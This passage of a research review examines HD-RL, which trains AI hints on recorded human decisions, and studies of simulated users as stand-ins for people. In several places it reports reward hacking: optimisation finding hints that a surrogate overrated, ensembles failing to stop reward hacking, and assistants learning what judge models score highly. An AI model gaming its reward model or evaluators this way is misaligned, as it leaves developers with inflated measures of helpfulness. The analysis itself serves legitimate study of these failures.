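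This is good evidence that the timing of a rating matters, and it comes from real people's choices even though a language model supplied the training feedback. But the human study had no group with an untrained chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the difference is improvement and how much is avoided harm. Outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate because a table listed every product's features.

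Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even if the simulation is inaccurate, because distorting beliefs that no longer affect the rating can't raise it. That removes the reward for exaggeration, but a simulation that is wrong about the facts would still reward bad recommendations. For diagnosis, there is no table of correct answers for new patients, so developers would need recorded outcomes or a simulation checked against them.

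## HD-RL: training explanations on recorded human decisions

Ratings measure what people think of advice, even when people give them after seeing the outcome. Shu and colleagues instead fitted a surrogate to the decisions people made after reading guidance, in a task where every decision has a known right answer. They call the method HD-RL (HD for human decisions). In a randomised experiment, people who read hints trained this way judged 63.8% of posts correctly, compared with 50.2% for people without hints. The improvement was smaller than the surrogate had predicted, and much of it probably came from hints that conveyed the generator's prediction of who wrote each post.

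### Posts and hints

The human-written posts come from Reddit and predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Shu and colleagues kept 2,260 of them, each 50 to 250 words long. GPT-5.4 summarised each post, then expanded the summary into a new post about as long as the original. It was instructed to write like a regular Reddit user and avoid familiar signs of AI writing, such as too many em dashes and words in groups of three. The researchers used 60% of these pairs to fit the surrogate, 25% to train the generator and 15% for the final experiment.

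Most people would find such posts hard to tell apart. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) concludes that people generally do no better than chance at distinguishing AI-generated content from human work, and that they find text harder than images or voices.

Each set of hints has two to six lines that begin "Look for" and often quote a few words from the post. The hints never state a verdict, because Shu and colleagues did not want to anchor readers to the model's answer. For the initial data, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 each wrote a set of hints for every post, and the researchers kept the two that differed most. Visitors to a public research website then judged posts, each shown with one set of hints, and learned the right answer after every decision. On average, 3.9 people judged each combination of post and hints.

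These untrained hints changed people's answers without making them more accurate. With GPT-5.4's hints, people correctly identified 66% of the human-written posts but only 37% of the AI-written ones. With Gemini's hints, the figures were 56% and 47%. Both pairs average 51.5%, so compared with Gemini's hints, GPT-5.4's only made people more likely to answer "human".

### Predicting the reader's answer

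Unlike SLOG's surrogate, HD-RL's predicts which answer the reader will give. Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight language model with its parameters frozen, reads the post and the hints. Each of five small neural networks converts the 5,120 numbers in the model's final layer into a probability that a reader will answer "AI", and the surrogate averages the five probabilities. Shu and colleagues kept the networks small because a whole language model fine-tuned on so few decisions might have learned chance patterns in the data.

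Averaging does not remove the shared errors that *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* warns about, and these five networks share their input features and training data. If Qwen's features omit something that influences people, none of the networks can use it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found several real cases of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent.

Shu and colleagues tested the surrogate on the fifth of the posts that they had left out of the fitting. Its average cross-entropy was 0.57, compared with 0.67 for a version given only the posts. Volunteers answered "AI" about 40% of the time, so forecasting 40% for every decision would also give about 0.67. The posts alone were therefore almost useless for predicting people's decisions, and nearly all of the surrogate's predictive power came from the hints, which are the part that training can change.

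A more demanding test is to predict which of two sets of hints for the same post will lead to more right answers. The surrogate was right 64.1% of the time, with half credit for ties, and 72.4% of the time when the two accuracies differed by at least 25 points. These figures understate how well it predicts, because few people judged each set. Suppose one set leads 60% of all readers to the right answer and the other leads 40%, and four people try each. Chance would often hide or reverse the difference, so a surrogate that always picked the better set would score only 71%.

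The surrogate was worse at predicting how much two sets would differ. Its predictions missed the observed difference in people's answers by 21 percentage points on average, while a forecast of no difference missed by 25. Noise also accounts for some of this error, but a generator in training would still have many mistakes to exploit.

### Training the generator

The generator starts as an ordinary copy of Qwen 3.6 27B, and training favours whichever of its eight sets of hints for a post earn above-average rewards. If q is the surrogate's probability that a reader will choose the correct answer, the training objective is the average of

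$$\log q\;-\;0.04\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;-\;0.001\,\ell$$

where ℓ is the length of the hints in tokens and π₀ is the untrained generator. An extra 100 tokens cost 0.1, about as much as a fall in q from 60% to 54%.

The logarithm makes an improvement count for more when q is low, without changing which of two sets scores higher. Raising q from 20% to 30% adds 0.41 to the reward, while raising it from 70% to 80% adds only 0.13. Training therefore concentrates on posts that readers are likely to misjudge, which with untrained hints were mostly the AI-written ones. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithm departs from their real goal of average accuracy, and suggest comparing it with a reward equal to q.

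The correct answer enters only through q. The generator receives the post but not the answer, in training and in use. To earn a high score, it has to infer who probably wrote the post and write hints that lead readers to that conclusion. The surrogate was also scoring unfamiliar text from the start of training, because it had learned from hints written by GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, not Qwen.

### The randomised experiment

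Shu and colleagues compared HD-RL with five other ways of producing hints, all using Qwen 3.6 27B, and with a no-hint condition. The accuracies in the table are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for practice and for differences between readers and between posts. They differ from the raw overall percentages by at most about 0.3 points.

| Hints | People | Decisions | Human-written posts | AI-written posts | Overall |
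|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | 325 | 3,779 | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |
| Trained on a language model's decisions | 350 | 3,758 | 61.9% | 48.3% | 55.2% |
| Trained on the model's own accuracy | 326 | 3,227 | 61.1% | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| Trained on people's preferences | 97 | 1,010 | 62.9% | 44.9% | 54.0% |
| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 38 | 716 | 63.3% | 42.6% | 53.1% |
| Untrained | 60 | 821 | 59.9% | 42.4% | 51.2% |
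| None | 81 | 1,478 | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |

HD-RL's 95% interval is 62.2% to 65.3%, well above the interval for the next-best method, the generator trained on a language model's decisions (53.5% to 56.8%).

HD-RL was also the only method with which people correctly identified more than half of the AI-written posts. Its readers answered "AI" for 60.7% of the AI-written posts and 33.4% of the human-written ones, while people without hints did so for about 45% of each. The improvement was not due to greater suspicion in general, since HD-RL's readers answered "AI" 46.6% of the time overall, compared with about 45% for people without hints.

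Prompting the model with examples helped much less than training it on thousands of decisions. The prompt showed Qwen some hints with which every reader had decided correctly and others with which only 20% had. Accuracy with the resulting hints was 53.1%, though only 38 people tested them.

### Why the other rewards fell short

The generator trained on its own accuracy wrote hints and then a verdict, and received a reward of 1 if the verdict was right and −1 if it was wrong. After training, its verdicts were right 85.6% of the time, but people who read its hints without the verdict were right only 54.7% of the time. The reward did not depend on whether the hints would lead a reader to the same verdict. For one AI-written post about a student's computing project, the hints drew attention to emotional vulnerability, conversational filler and casual grammar, which readers tend to associate with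 human writers.

Preference training is closely comparable to HD-RL. Shu and colleagues collected 18,891 choices between two sets of hints from 1,819 people, and fitted five networks of almost the same design as HD-RL's to the same kind of features, so the main difference is that the data recorded preferences instead of decisions. Those preferences contained almost no information about which hints were useful. For AI-written posts where one set of hints suggested an AI author and the other a human one, people preferred the set that suggested AI only 50.8% of the time. They had a clearer preference for length, choosing the longer set 58.7% of the time when the difference was over 50 words.

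Readers of the preference-trained hints did not get worse at the task, unlike the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments. They were 2.8 points more accurate than readers of untrained hints, but this difference is uncertain because the two groups had only 97 and 60 people.

For the generator trained on a language model's decisions, Qwen acted as the reader and made 21,263 decisions, as many as the volunteers had made. The surrogate fitted to Qwen's decisions predicted its reader much better than the one fitted to people's, with a cross-entropy on new posts of 0.15 compared with 0.57. But Qwen was far better than people at recognising AI-written text, identifying 66.4% of the AI-written posts with the untrained hints, compared with the volunteers' 41.2%. Hints trained on Qwen's decisions brought people to 55.2%, so synthetic decisions produced at most a small part of HD-RL's gain.

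### Predicted and actual accuracy

After the experiment, Shu and colleagues compared the surrogate's predictions with people's decisions for the four trained generators. The table uses raw percentages, and a positive error means the surrogate predicted better decisions than people made.

| Hints | Posts | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | AI-written | 69.4% | 60.7% | +8.7 |
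| HD-RL | Human-written | 72.9% | 66.6% | +6.3 |
| HD-RL | All | 71.2% | 63.7% | +7.5 |
| Language model's decisions | AI-written | 46.8% | 48.2% | −1.4 |
| Language model's decisions | Human-written | 63.1% | 61.8% | +1.3 |
| Language model's decisions | All | 55.1% | 55.1% | 0.0 |
| Own accuracy | AI-written | 43.1% | 48.1% | −5.0 |
| Own accuracy | Human-written | 53.4% | 61.0% | −7.6 |
| Own accuracy | All | 48.4% | 54.7% | −6.3 |
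| Preferences | AI-written | 40.3% | 45.0% | −4.7 |
| Preferences | Human-written | 61.8% | 63.0% | −1.2 |
| Preferences | All | 51.4% | 54.3% | −2.9 |

The absolute errors for the two kinds of post average 4.5 points across the four generators. Shu and colleagues take this as evidence that the surrogate closely tracks people even on hints from newly trained generators. That is fair as a description of the average, but the direction of the errors also matters for training. The surrogate's predictions were too high for both kinds of post only for HD-RL, the only generator trained against it. For the other three, its overall prediction was accurate or too low.

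The results for the other generators also help rule out the possibility that the surrogate overestimated accuracy only because people in the final experiment were worse at the task than the earlier volunteers. In that case, it should have overestimated accuracy for every generator's hints, but it mostly underestimated accuracy for the other generators' hints. Optimisation seems instead to have found hints that the surrogate overrated. A developer could not have corrected for this in advance by subtracting a fixed amount from the surrogate's predictions, because that would have made most of the underestimates worse.

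The share of the predicted gain that was real depends on the starting point. Before training, people were right 51.3% of the time with the hints in the surrogate's own data, and a surrogate fitted to those decisions should predict about the same average. From that starting point, HD-RL's predicted gain is 19.9 percentage points and its actual gain is 12.4, so about 62% of the predicted gain was real. This estimate is rough because the 51.3% comes from different posts and different hint writers. Compared with the generator trained on its own accuracy, only 39% of HD-RL's predicted advantage was real.

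Selection error may explain part of the shortfall, but unfamiliar hints probably matter too. To separate the two, one could fit a second surrogate to a different half of the original decisions and use it to score the finished hints. The second surrogate would not repeat errors caused by chance in the first half, but it would probably repeat errors caused by gaps in the kinds of hints tested.

The averages also don't show whether higher-scoring hints still led to better decisions among HD-RL's own hints. The published ranking tests cover only the original, untrained hints. If the surrogate could no longer rank the trained ones, further training against it would be useless, even though earlier training had worked. Shu and colleagues now have 3,779 decisions made with the trained hints, which they could use to check the ranking or fit a better surrogate for another round of training.

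### A verdict in other words?

The generator has to guess whether a human or an AI wrote a post, so its hints might help mainly by revealing that guess. In an example from Shu and colleagues, an AI-written post describes being "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. One possible hint is to look for neatly balanced emotional contrasts, which suggests an AI author. Another is to look for informal emotive language, which suggests a human author, even though both hints refer to the same words. A reader who follows either hint may be responding more to how it describes the evidence than to the evidence itself.

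To see how often this happened, the researchers had GPT-5.4 read the hints without the posts and classify each set as suggesting a human or an AI author. It used lists of typical words, such as "polished" and "balanced" for AI, and "typo" and "slang" for people. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of HD-RL's hints suggested AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method.

That difference is almost enough to explain how accurate HD-RL's readers were on AI-written posts. In the initial data, people were right about these posts 65.3% of the time when the hints suggested AI and 37.3% of the time when they suggested a person. Combining those rates with HD-RL's mix of hints gives

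$$0.814 \times 65.3\% + 0.186 \times 37.3\% \approx 60.1\%$$

The actual figure was 60.7%, so HD-RL seems to have helped by suggesting the right author more often. There was little sign that each hint became more convincing or taught readers more.

The same calculation suggests why the surrogate's prediction may have been too high. If every hint for an AI-written post had suggested AI, accuracy would have been about 65.3%, but the surrogate predicted 69.4%. That prediction seems to imply that people would follow HD-RL's hints more readily than they had followed similar hints before. The surrogate also had few such hints to learn from, since the volunteers' 41.2% accuracy on AI-written posts implies that only about 14% of the original hints for those posts suggested AI.

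Earlier studies also suggest that the improvement comes from conveying a verdict. *Who's the Author?* (Bao, Baumler and colleagues) tested two types of explanation with 95 people identifying authors, and neither improved overall accuracy. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with help from a classifier that was right 87% of the time. Highlighting important words without revealing the classifier's answer helped only slightly. Showing the answer improved accuracy by about 21% relative to no help, and also stating the classifier's accuracy raised the improvement to about 46%. HD-RL's relative improvement over no hints is about 27%. The tasks differ, but this is closer to the effect of showing an answer than to that of explanations alone.

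Shu and colleagues did not include a group that saw only the model's verdict, so their experiment can't show whether the hints work any better than the verdict alone. The verdict might well produce more right answers, since the Qwen model trained on its own accuracy was right 85.6% of the time, over 20 points above HD-RL's readers. The strongest current models need no special training for this kind of task. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. Texts that combine human ideas with AI prose, like the rewritten Reddit posts, are harder. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model on a smaller sample, recognised the AI prose in 81.2% of them, although that category also includes human texts with very light AI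 editing.

Giving people hints is therefore not the best way to sort these posts correctly, but the task is a useful test bed because the model has information that people lack and people still make the decision. In medicine, a doctor may have information about the patient that the model lacks, so guidance that mostly passes on the model's answer could be less helpful or even harmful.

An implied verdict can mislead people when it is wrong, just as an explicit one can. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), people who saw a model's prediction about a video were more accurate than either people or the model alone, but wrong predictions often made them less accurate. In our initial data, people were right about AI-written posts only 37.3% of the time when the hints suggested a human author, compared with 45.6% for people in the later experiment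 who had no hints. An implied verdict also gives readers no indication of how sure the model is, whereas an explicit one can include a probability.

Two of HD-RL's developers, Guo and Hullman, had already proposed a way to separate the two effects. *Explanations are a Means to an End* distinguishes the information an explanation reveals by itself from the information it helps people find in the case. It also proves that an explanation calculated from the case cannot help an ideal reader, who would already have extracted everything relevant, so explanations can help real people only because people miss things. The simplest test for HD-RL would be to show some people the hints without the posts. If they were right about as often as people who saw both, the hints would mainly be telling people the answer, whereas much lower accuracy would mean the hints were helping people read the posts.

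Another test would be to take the hints away after a while and see whether readers stayed more accurate. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), a study of 254 Czech speakers, people who received immediate feedback learned to tell AI-generated text from human text and to judge their own ability better. In their final experiment, Shu and colleagues found no significant improvement as people judged more posts, but most people judged only a few, and nobody tested them afterwards without hints.

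### Identifying a speaker's party

Shu and colleagues repeated the procedure with short speeches from the US Congress, asking people whether each speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. They fitted a new surrogate to 11,615 decisions that 2,413 people made about 1,200 speeches. They trained the generator on another 500 speeches and tested the hints on 300 more, with 480 people making 4,787 decisions.

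| Hints | People | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HD-RL | 170 | 61.7% | 59.3% to 64.1% |
| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 110 | 51.2% | 48.1% to 54.2% |
| None | 200 | 50.7% | 48.4% to 52.9% |

The gain over no hints was 11.0 points, which is not far below the 13.6 points for posts, even though this task had little more than half as many recorded decisions. This makes it less likely that the main result depended on a peculiarity of AI-written text. It also suggests that the method may need fewer than 20,000 decisions, though the two tasks may differ in difficulty.

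The party experiment is less informative about the score, because Shu and colleagues did not publish the surrogate's predictions or the results for the other trained generators. They also did not classify the hints by the party they suggested. A generator could again have worked out the answer and hinted at it, perhaps by recognising a speech from its training data. The task's difficulty also depends on the dates of the speeches, which Shu and colleagues do not state. The speech data come from *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, in which Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) studied speeches from 1873 to 2016 and estimated that an observer could infer a speaker's party from a single utterance far more easily in recent years.

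### Timing, volunteers and a single training run

The groups were not all open at the same time, so their members may have differed in ways that random assignment could not balance. People without hints made an average of 18 decisions each, while those who read HD-RL's hints made 12. This difference may have arisen because the groups attracted different kinds of visitor, or because the hints affected how soon people left.

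Differences between readers could matter a lot in this task. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, asked people to identify AI-written articles. Four people who had little experience with language models, or had never used them for writing, did barely better than chance. Five who often used the models for writing detected 92.7% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. A group with more of these experienced users would score higher whatever hints it received.

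But the imbalance would have to be large to produce HD-RL's result. On Russell and colleagues' articles, experienced users were right about 42 percentage points more often than the others. If the gap were as wide for Reddit posts, the share of experienced users would have to be about 32 percentage points higher in the HD-RL group than in the group without hints to explain the 13.6-point difference. The gap is probably narrower for short posts designed to look human, so the imbalance would probably have to be even larger. HD-RL's lead of about nine points over the other two large groups is more secure than its lead over the smaller groups, because the three largest groups are similar in size and probably ran at about the same time.

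Russell and colleagues' results also suggest that 63.8% could be improved on considerably. Five experienced users, deciding by majority vote and without hints, misjudged only one of 300 articles. The articles were longer than the Reddit posts and came from older models, though, so the limit for these posts may be closer to 63.8% than that result suggests.

The participants were unpaid volunteers who had chosen to visit a site about detecting fake media, and Shu and colleagues collected no information about their age, education or experience with AI. Both the surrogate's data and the final test came from this population. The surrogate's predictions might be less accurate for people who are under time pressure, have money at stake or have no interest in the subject. A surrogate fitted to curious volunteers could also overestimate how carefully employees would read hints they see many times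 a day.

Finally, the results cover one HD-RL generator per task, trained with a single set of penalties. Shu and colleagues did not test earlier versions on people or report how far training had moved the generator from its starting point, so it is unclear whether readers' accuracy was still rising, had levelled off or had begun to fall when training stopped. Testing three earlier versions on about 1,500 decisions each would take less than a third as many decisions as the final experiment.

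## Simulated users as stand-ins for people

Shu and colleagues collected more than 52,000 decisions from people to train and test hints for two tasks. Many developers avoid that expense by using a simulated user, a language model that plays the person in conversations with the system they are training or testing. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 5 plays every user. Gains measured with simulated users can disappear when real people use the system. Simulators fitted to human data have done better, but only when the data came from a similar task.

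### One assistant, four simulated users

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, and varied only the simulated user. All four simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, and three were prompted to act like a person. The first of these invented the whole conversation, the second began with a real person's opening message, and the third also took on a random personality, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. The fourth simulator was fine-tuned to reproduce people's messages in 268,636 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models.

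Each simulated conversation lasted up to five turns. The simulator was given the user's goal, but the assistant had to infer it from the messages. Two other language models, also given the goal, scored each conversation for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning raised the average score. The simulator therefore affected training only through the messages it wrote.

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants at once. For at least five turns, participants saw two anonymous replies side by side, chose the better one and continued from there. The assistants were the untrained one, one trained with the basic prompted user and one trained with the fine-tuned user. The table gives scores out of 100. Win rates are against the untrained assistant, with a tie counting as half a win. The benchmark is WildBench, a set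 of 1,024 real conversations judged by different language models.

| Simulated user in training | Score with that user, before and after training | Score with a new fine-tuned user | Win rate on WildBench | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 61.1 | – | – |
| Basic prompt | 68.5 to 88.5 | 73.0 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Prompt and real first message | 63.3 to 86.8 | 74.7 | 59.9% | Not tested |
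| Prompt, real first message and personality | 63.1 to 83.8 | 76.8 | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 60.9 to 82.5 | 82.8 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the basic prompted user raised the score by 20 points, but people liked the resulting assistant no better than the untrained one (95% interval for how often they chose it, 46.5% to 54.9%). Training with the fine-tuned user raised the score by about as much, and people preferred that assistant to the untrained one (54.3% to 61.8%). They also chose it over the assistant trained with the basic prompted user 57.3% of the time.

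This difference would not have shown up in tests with the basic prompted user, where the two trained assistants scored 88.5 and 88.7. With the new fine-tuned user, which was not used in training, their scores differed by almost 10 points. But the assistant trained with the basic prompt still showed a 12-point improvement in those tests that people did not notice. The scores came from the same two judges as in training, so the assistant may partly have learned what those judges score highly.

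Suh and colleagues blame the failure on how predictable prompted users are. Such users write clear, cooperative follow-ups, so the assistant practises on a narrow range of conversations. The researchers compared assistants trained with the second prompted user and with the fine-tuned one. The gap between them stayed about the same throughout conversations with a prompted user, but widened as conversations with the fine-tuned user went on.

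This is good evidence about transfer from simulated users to people, but it measures preference, not decision accuracy. Participants explained their choices by citing headings, length and a personal tone, none of which makes a decision more accurate. On WildBench, the fine-tuned user's advantage over the basic prompt was largest for creative writing (12.9 percentage points) and not significant for mathematics or coding, where answers are more often right or wrong.

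### Cooperative customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The tasks came from τ-bench, a test in which a customer asks an AI agent to change a flight booking or a shop order, and software checks whether the agent made the right changes. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest one.

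On a 100-point index of similarity to people's behaviour, results and ratings, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. GPT-4o's messages illustrate some of the differences:

| Share of messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

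Zhou and colleagues counted these features by matching words and patterns, so the figures are approximate. Each difference could still make guidance look more useful than it is.

- **Fuller information.** Simulated customers tend to supply names and order numbers at the start, while people often leave them out. Advice based on a complete description may be much better than advice based on what a hurried person remembers to mention.
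- **Patience with errors.** When something goes wrong, a simulated user often politely tries another route. That can rescue poor guidance that a real reader would abandon or follow into a mistake.
- **Uniformity.** A thousand simulated readers who behave alike mostly test one kind of reader. Real groups include people who skim, misunderstand or distrust the text.
- **Open uncertainty.** A user who admits to being unsure gives the assistant a chance to explain, but a confused person may not mention it. This error can also go the other way, because one specialised simulator, UserLM, expressed uncertainty in only 3.0% of messages.
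- **Generous ratings.** GPT-5.1 rated the conversations higher overall than people did, by 18% of the rating scale, although it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. The danger is that fluent but unhelpful guidance may gain more from this generosity than useful guidance does.

The 14-point gap in success is only a rough measure of inflation. The people were also playing a role, and may have followed their instructions less carefully than a model would. The software's verdicts were also questionable, since people considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures successful.

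The error also varies with the task and the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks so that an agent's success rate with a simulated user would average 50%. With people in the United States it averaged 45.2%, but the gap was larger for some groups of tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time, and on tasks where all five simulated runs had failed, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. (Part of the second gap is probably chance, since some tasks that failed five times would have succeeded on a sixth attempt.) The average error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. On the full set of shopping tasks, changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success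 rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

### Deciding whether to rely on an answer

Guidance can also fail because readers trust it too much or too little. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tried to replicate part of Rel-A.I., a study of when people rely on AI. In the original study, 50 people saw the beginning of an AI agent's answer to a question and chose whether to use that answer or look one up themselves. The questions covered five subjects, and the agent expressed strong certainty (such as "I'm certain it's"), moderate certainty ("I think it's") or weak certainty ("I'm not sure it's").

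Wang and Hu gave the same 90 questions to open language models. The table shows how often people used the answer and the average probability that two of the models assigned to using it. The first three rows are averages over the five subjects, and the last two are differences between subjects at moderate certainty.

| | People | Mistral Small | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong certainty | 86.7% | 42.9% | 35.1% |
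| Moderate certainty | 54.3% | 33.2% | 22.4% |
| Weak certainty | 9.4% | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Mathematics minus law | +8.9 points | +11.3 points | +48.5 points |
| Algebra minus philosophy | +7.1 points | −17.3 points | +45.0 points |

Both models reproduced the order of the certainty effect but not its size. Moving from weak to strong certainty raised reliance by 77.3 points among people, 31.9 with Mistral Small and 34.8 with Qwen 72B.

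The models reproduced the effects of subject less accurately. Mistral Small had the smallest errors of the four models tested this way, but its reliance rates differed from people's by 22.5 points on average, and its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points. Assuming that subject made no difference would have given an average error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that a repeat with 50 new people would differ from the original by about 3.5. Eight differences between subjects were clear in the human data, and Mistral Small got the direction right for four of them. The smaller Qwen 7B got seven right, but all eight compared mathematics or algebra with a humanities subject, so a general preference for mathematical questions could produce the same result.

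Errors like Mistral Small's would make confident, wrong guidance look safer than it is. After a strong expression of certainty, the model would look up the answer 57% of the time, compared with 13% for people.

The comparison relies on one small study without individual responses, and Wang and Hu had to reconstruct which certainty phrase went with which question. They also didn't test any frontier models, so the size of the errors may be different for the strongest current systems.

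### A reader who already knows the answer

Stronger models bring a different problem, because they may not need the guidance. Suppose a reader knows the answer in a share k of cases whatever the hints contain, and is right with probability h in the rest, where the hints matter. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = k + (1-k)\,h$$

With Shu and colleagues' untrained hints, people were 51.3% accurate and a language model was 76.4% accurate. If people knew none of the answers beforehand, and the hints worked equally well for both on questions they couldn't already answer, the model must have been able to answer about 52% of the questions without hints. Hints that raised people's accuracy by 10 points would then raise the model's by only about 5, and hints no better than a coin toss would still leave the model 76% accurate.

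This effect alone would not change which hints scored best, but knowledge can also determine which hints a reader can use. "Look for unusually polished phrasing" may help a model that has learned how AI-written text differs from ordinary writing, and mean nothing to someone who has not. Training on the model's decisions would then favour hints for experts, which may be why hints trained this way brought people to only 55.2%, against 63.8% for hints trained on human decisions. Comparing the simulated reader's accuracy with and without guidance, as ConfGuide did with its simulated doctors, removes the part that comes from prior knowledge alone, but not the advantage of understanding an expert's hint.

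Simulated users also seem too capable in other settings. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025), language models completed more tasks than people when navigating apps, and reported fewer problems. People explored several options when they were unsure which to choose, while the models took the most likely one. Instructing a model to act less capable may not solve this. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) argues that simulators need enforced limits on what they know.

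A model's own accuracy is also a poor guide to how well people do with its help. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with the help of either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B. Working alone, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama, but people who used GPT-4o were only five to nine points more accurate than those who used Llama. This was partly because users left out information that the models had when working alone, and partly because users sometimes caught a model's mistakes.

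### Why developers simulate anyway

The main argument for simulation is cost. Suh and colleagues paid each participant $10 for one session, so the roughly 100,000 conversations in one of their training runs would have cost about $1 million with people. With a simulator, a run took about three days on eight graphics processors. Simulation also spares people from conversations with a half-trained system, which might give them harmful advice.

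Simulated users also make tests easier to repeat. A developer can test ten versions of an assistant with the same simulated user, or rerun a test after fixing a fault, without recruiting anyone or worrying that the new participants are more skilled than the last ones.

Simulators could therefore be useful for ranking methods even if their absolute figures are wrong, but there is little evidence for this. In Suh and colleagues' tests, the new fine-tuned simulated user picked out the same assistant as best of three as people did, while the basic prompted one barely distinguished the top two. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many systems in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and level of difficulty, and reporting whether the ranking holds. They could not test how often it does, because they compared simulated users with people on only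 one agent.

### Does human data make a better simulator?

Improving simulators' prompts has had mixed results. Real opening messages and varied personalities improved Suh and colleagues' assistants on WildBench, but neither helped as much as the fine-tuned simulator did. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the differences they found between simulators and people, and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features became more human, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Wang and Hu gave one model a range of personalities, which brought its average reliance closer to people's but made its errors about subjects worse.

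A larger prompted model is not necessarily more realistic either. When Suh and colleagues replaced their most elaborate prompted user with newer models of up to 32 billion parameters, the assistants did not improve significantly. Enlarging the fine-tuned user from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%. A bigger model can learn more from people's messages, but without such data it may only write more fluently.

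Chang and colleagues provide the clearest support for using human data in tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned a simulator on some of their recorded conversations, which raised the correlation between simulated and real accuracy on new questions by 0.22 to 0.26.

Training simulators on human data may not help if the data is of the wrong kind. Of the 31 simulators Zhou and colleagues tested, four had been fine-tuned by other researchers to imitate users or act more like people. These four scored between 46.9 and 67.2 for similarity to people, below most of the prompted models. Qwen2.5-7B, a prompted model of about the same size, scored 69.5, so their small size does not explain the low scores. One of the four, UserLM, was trained on WildChat, which worked well for Suh and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues think the specialised models had trouble following detailed instructions about a booking,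 and ordinary chats contain few examples of a customer following such instructions.

Sounding human is also an unreliable goal for a simulator. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 360 people saw a real user's reply next to a simulated one and guessed which was real. For chat messages, they picked the simulated reply 49% of the time when the simulator was only fine-tuned on human replies, and 57% after reinforcement learning that rewarded replies for seeming human to an AI judge. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time, so the extra training made the simulated replies seem more human than the real ones. The researchers had already capped the reward to discourage this. They did not test whether either simulator would train a better assistant.

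Recorded conversations can also be useful without a simulator. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant to write single replies to real conversations from WildChat. On WildBench, it beat every assistant trained with a prompted user and roughly matched the one trained with the fine-tuned user (a 49.3% win rate). WildBench favours this method because the benchmark also tests single replies to real conversations. In longer simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored higher.

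A fitted simulator, like any frozen surrogate, becomes less reliable as training changes what the assistant writes. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations from real ones and continuing for only a few turns. This limits how far errors can build up, but makes it harder for the assistant to learn the value of an early question. They also suggest retraining the simulator on conversations between people and the new assistant, which requires some of the data collection that simulation was meant to avoid.
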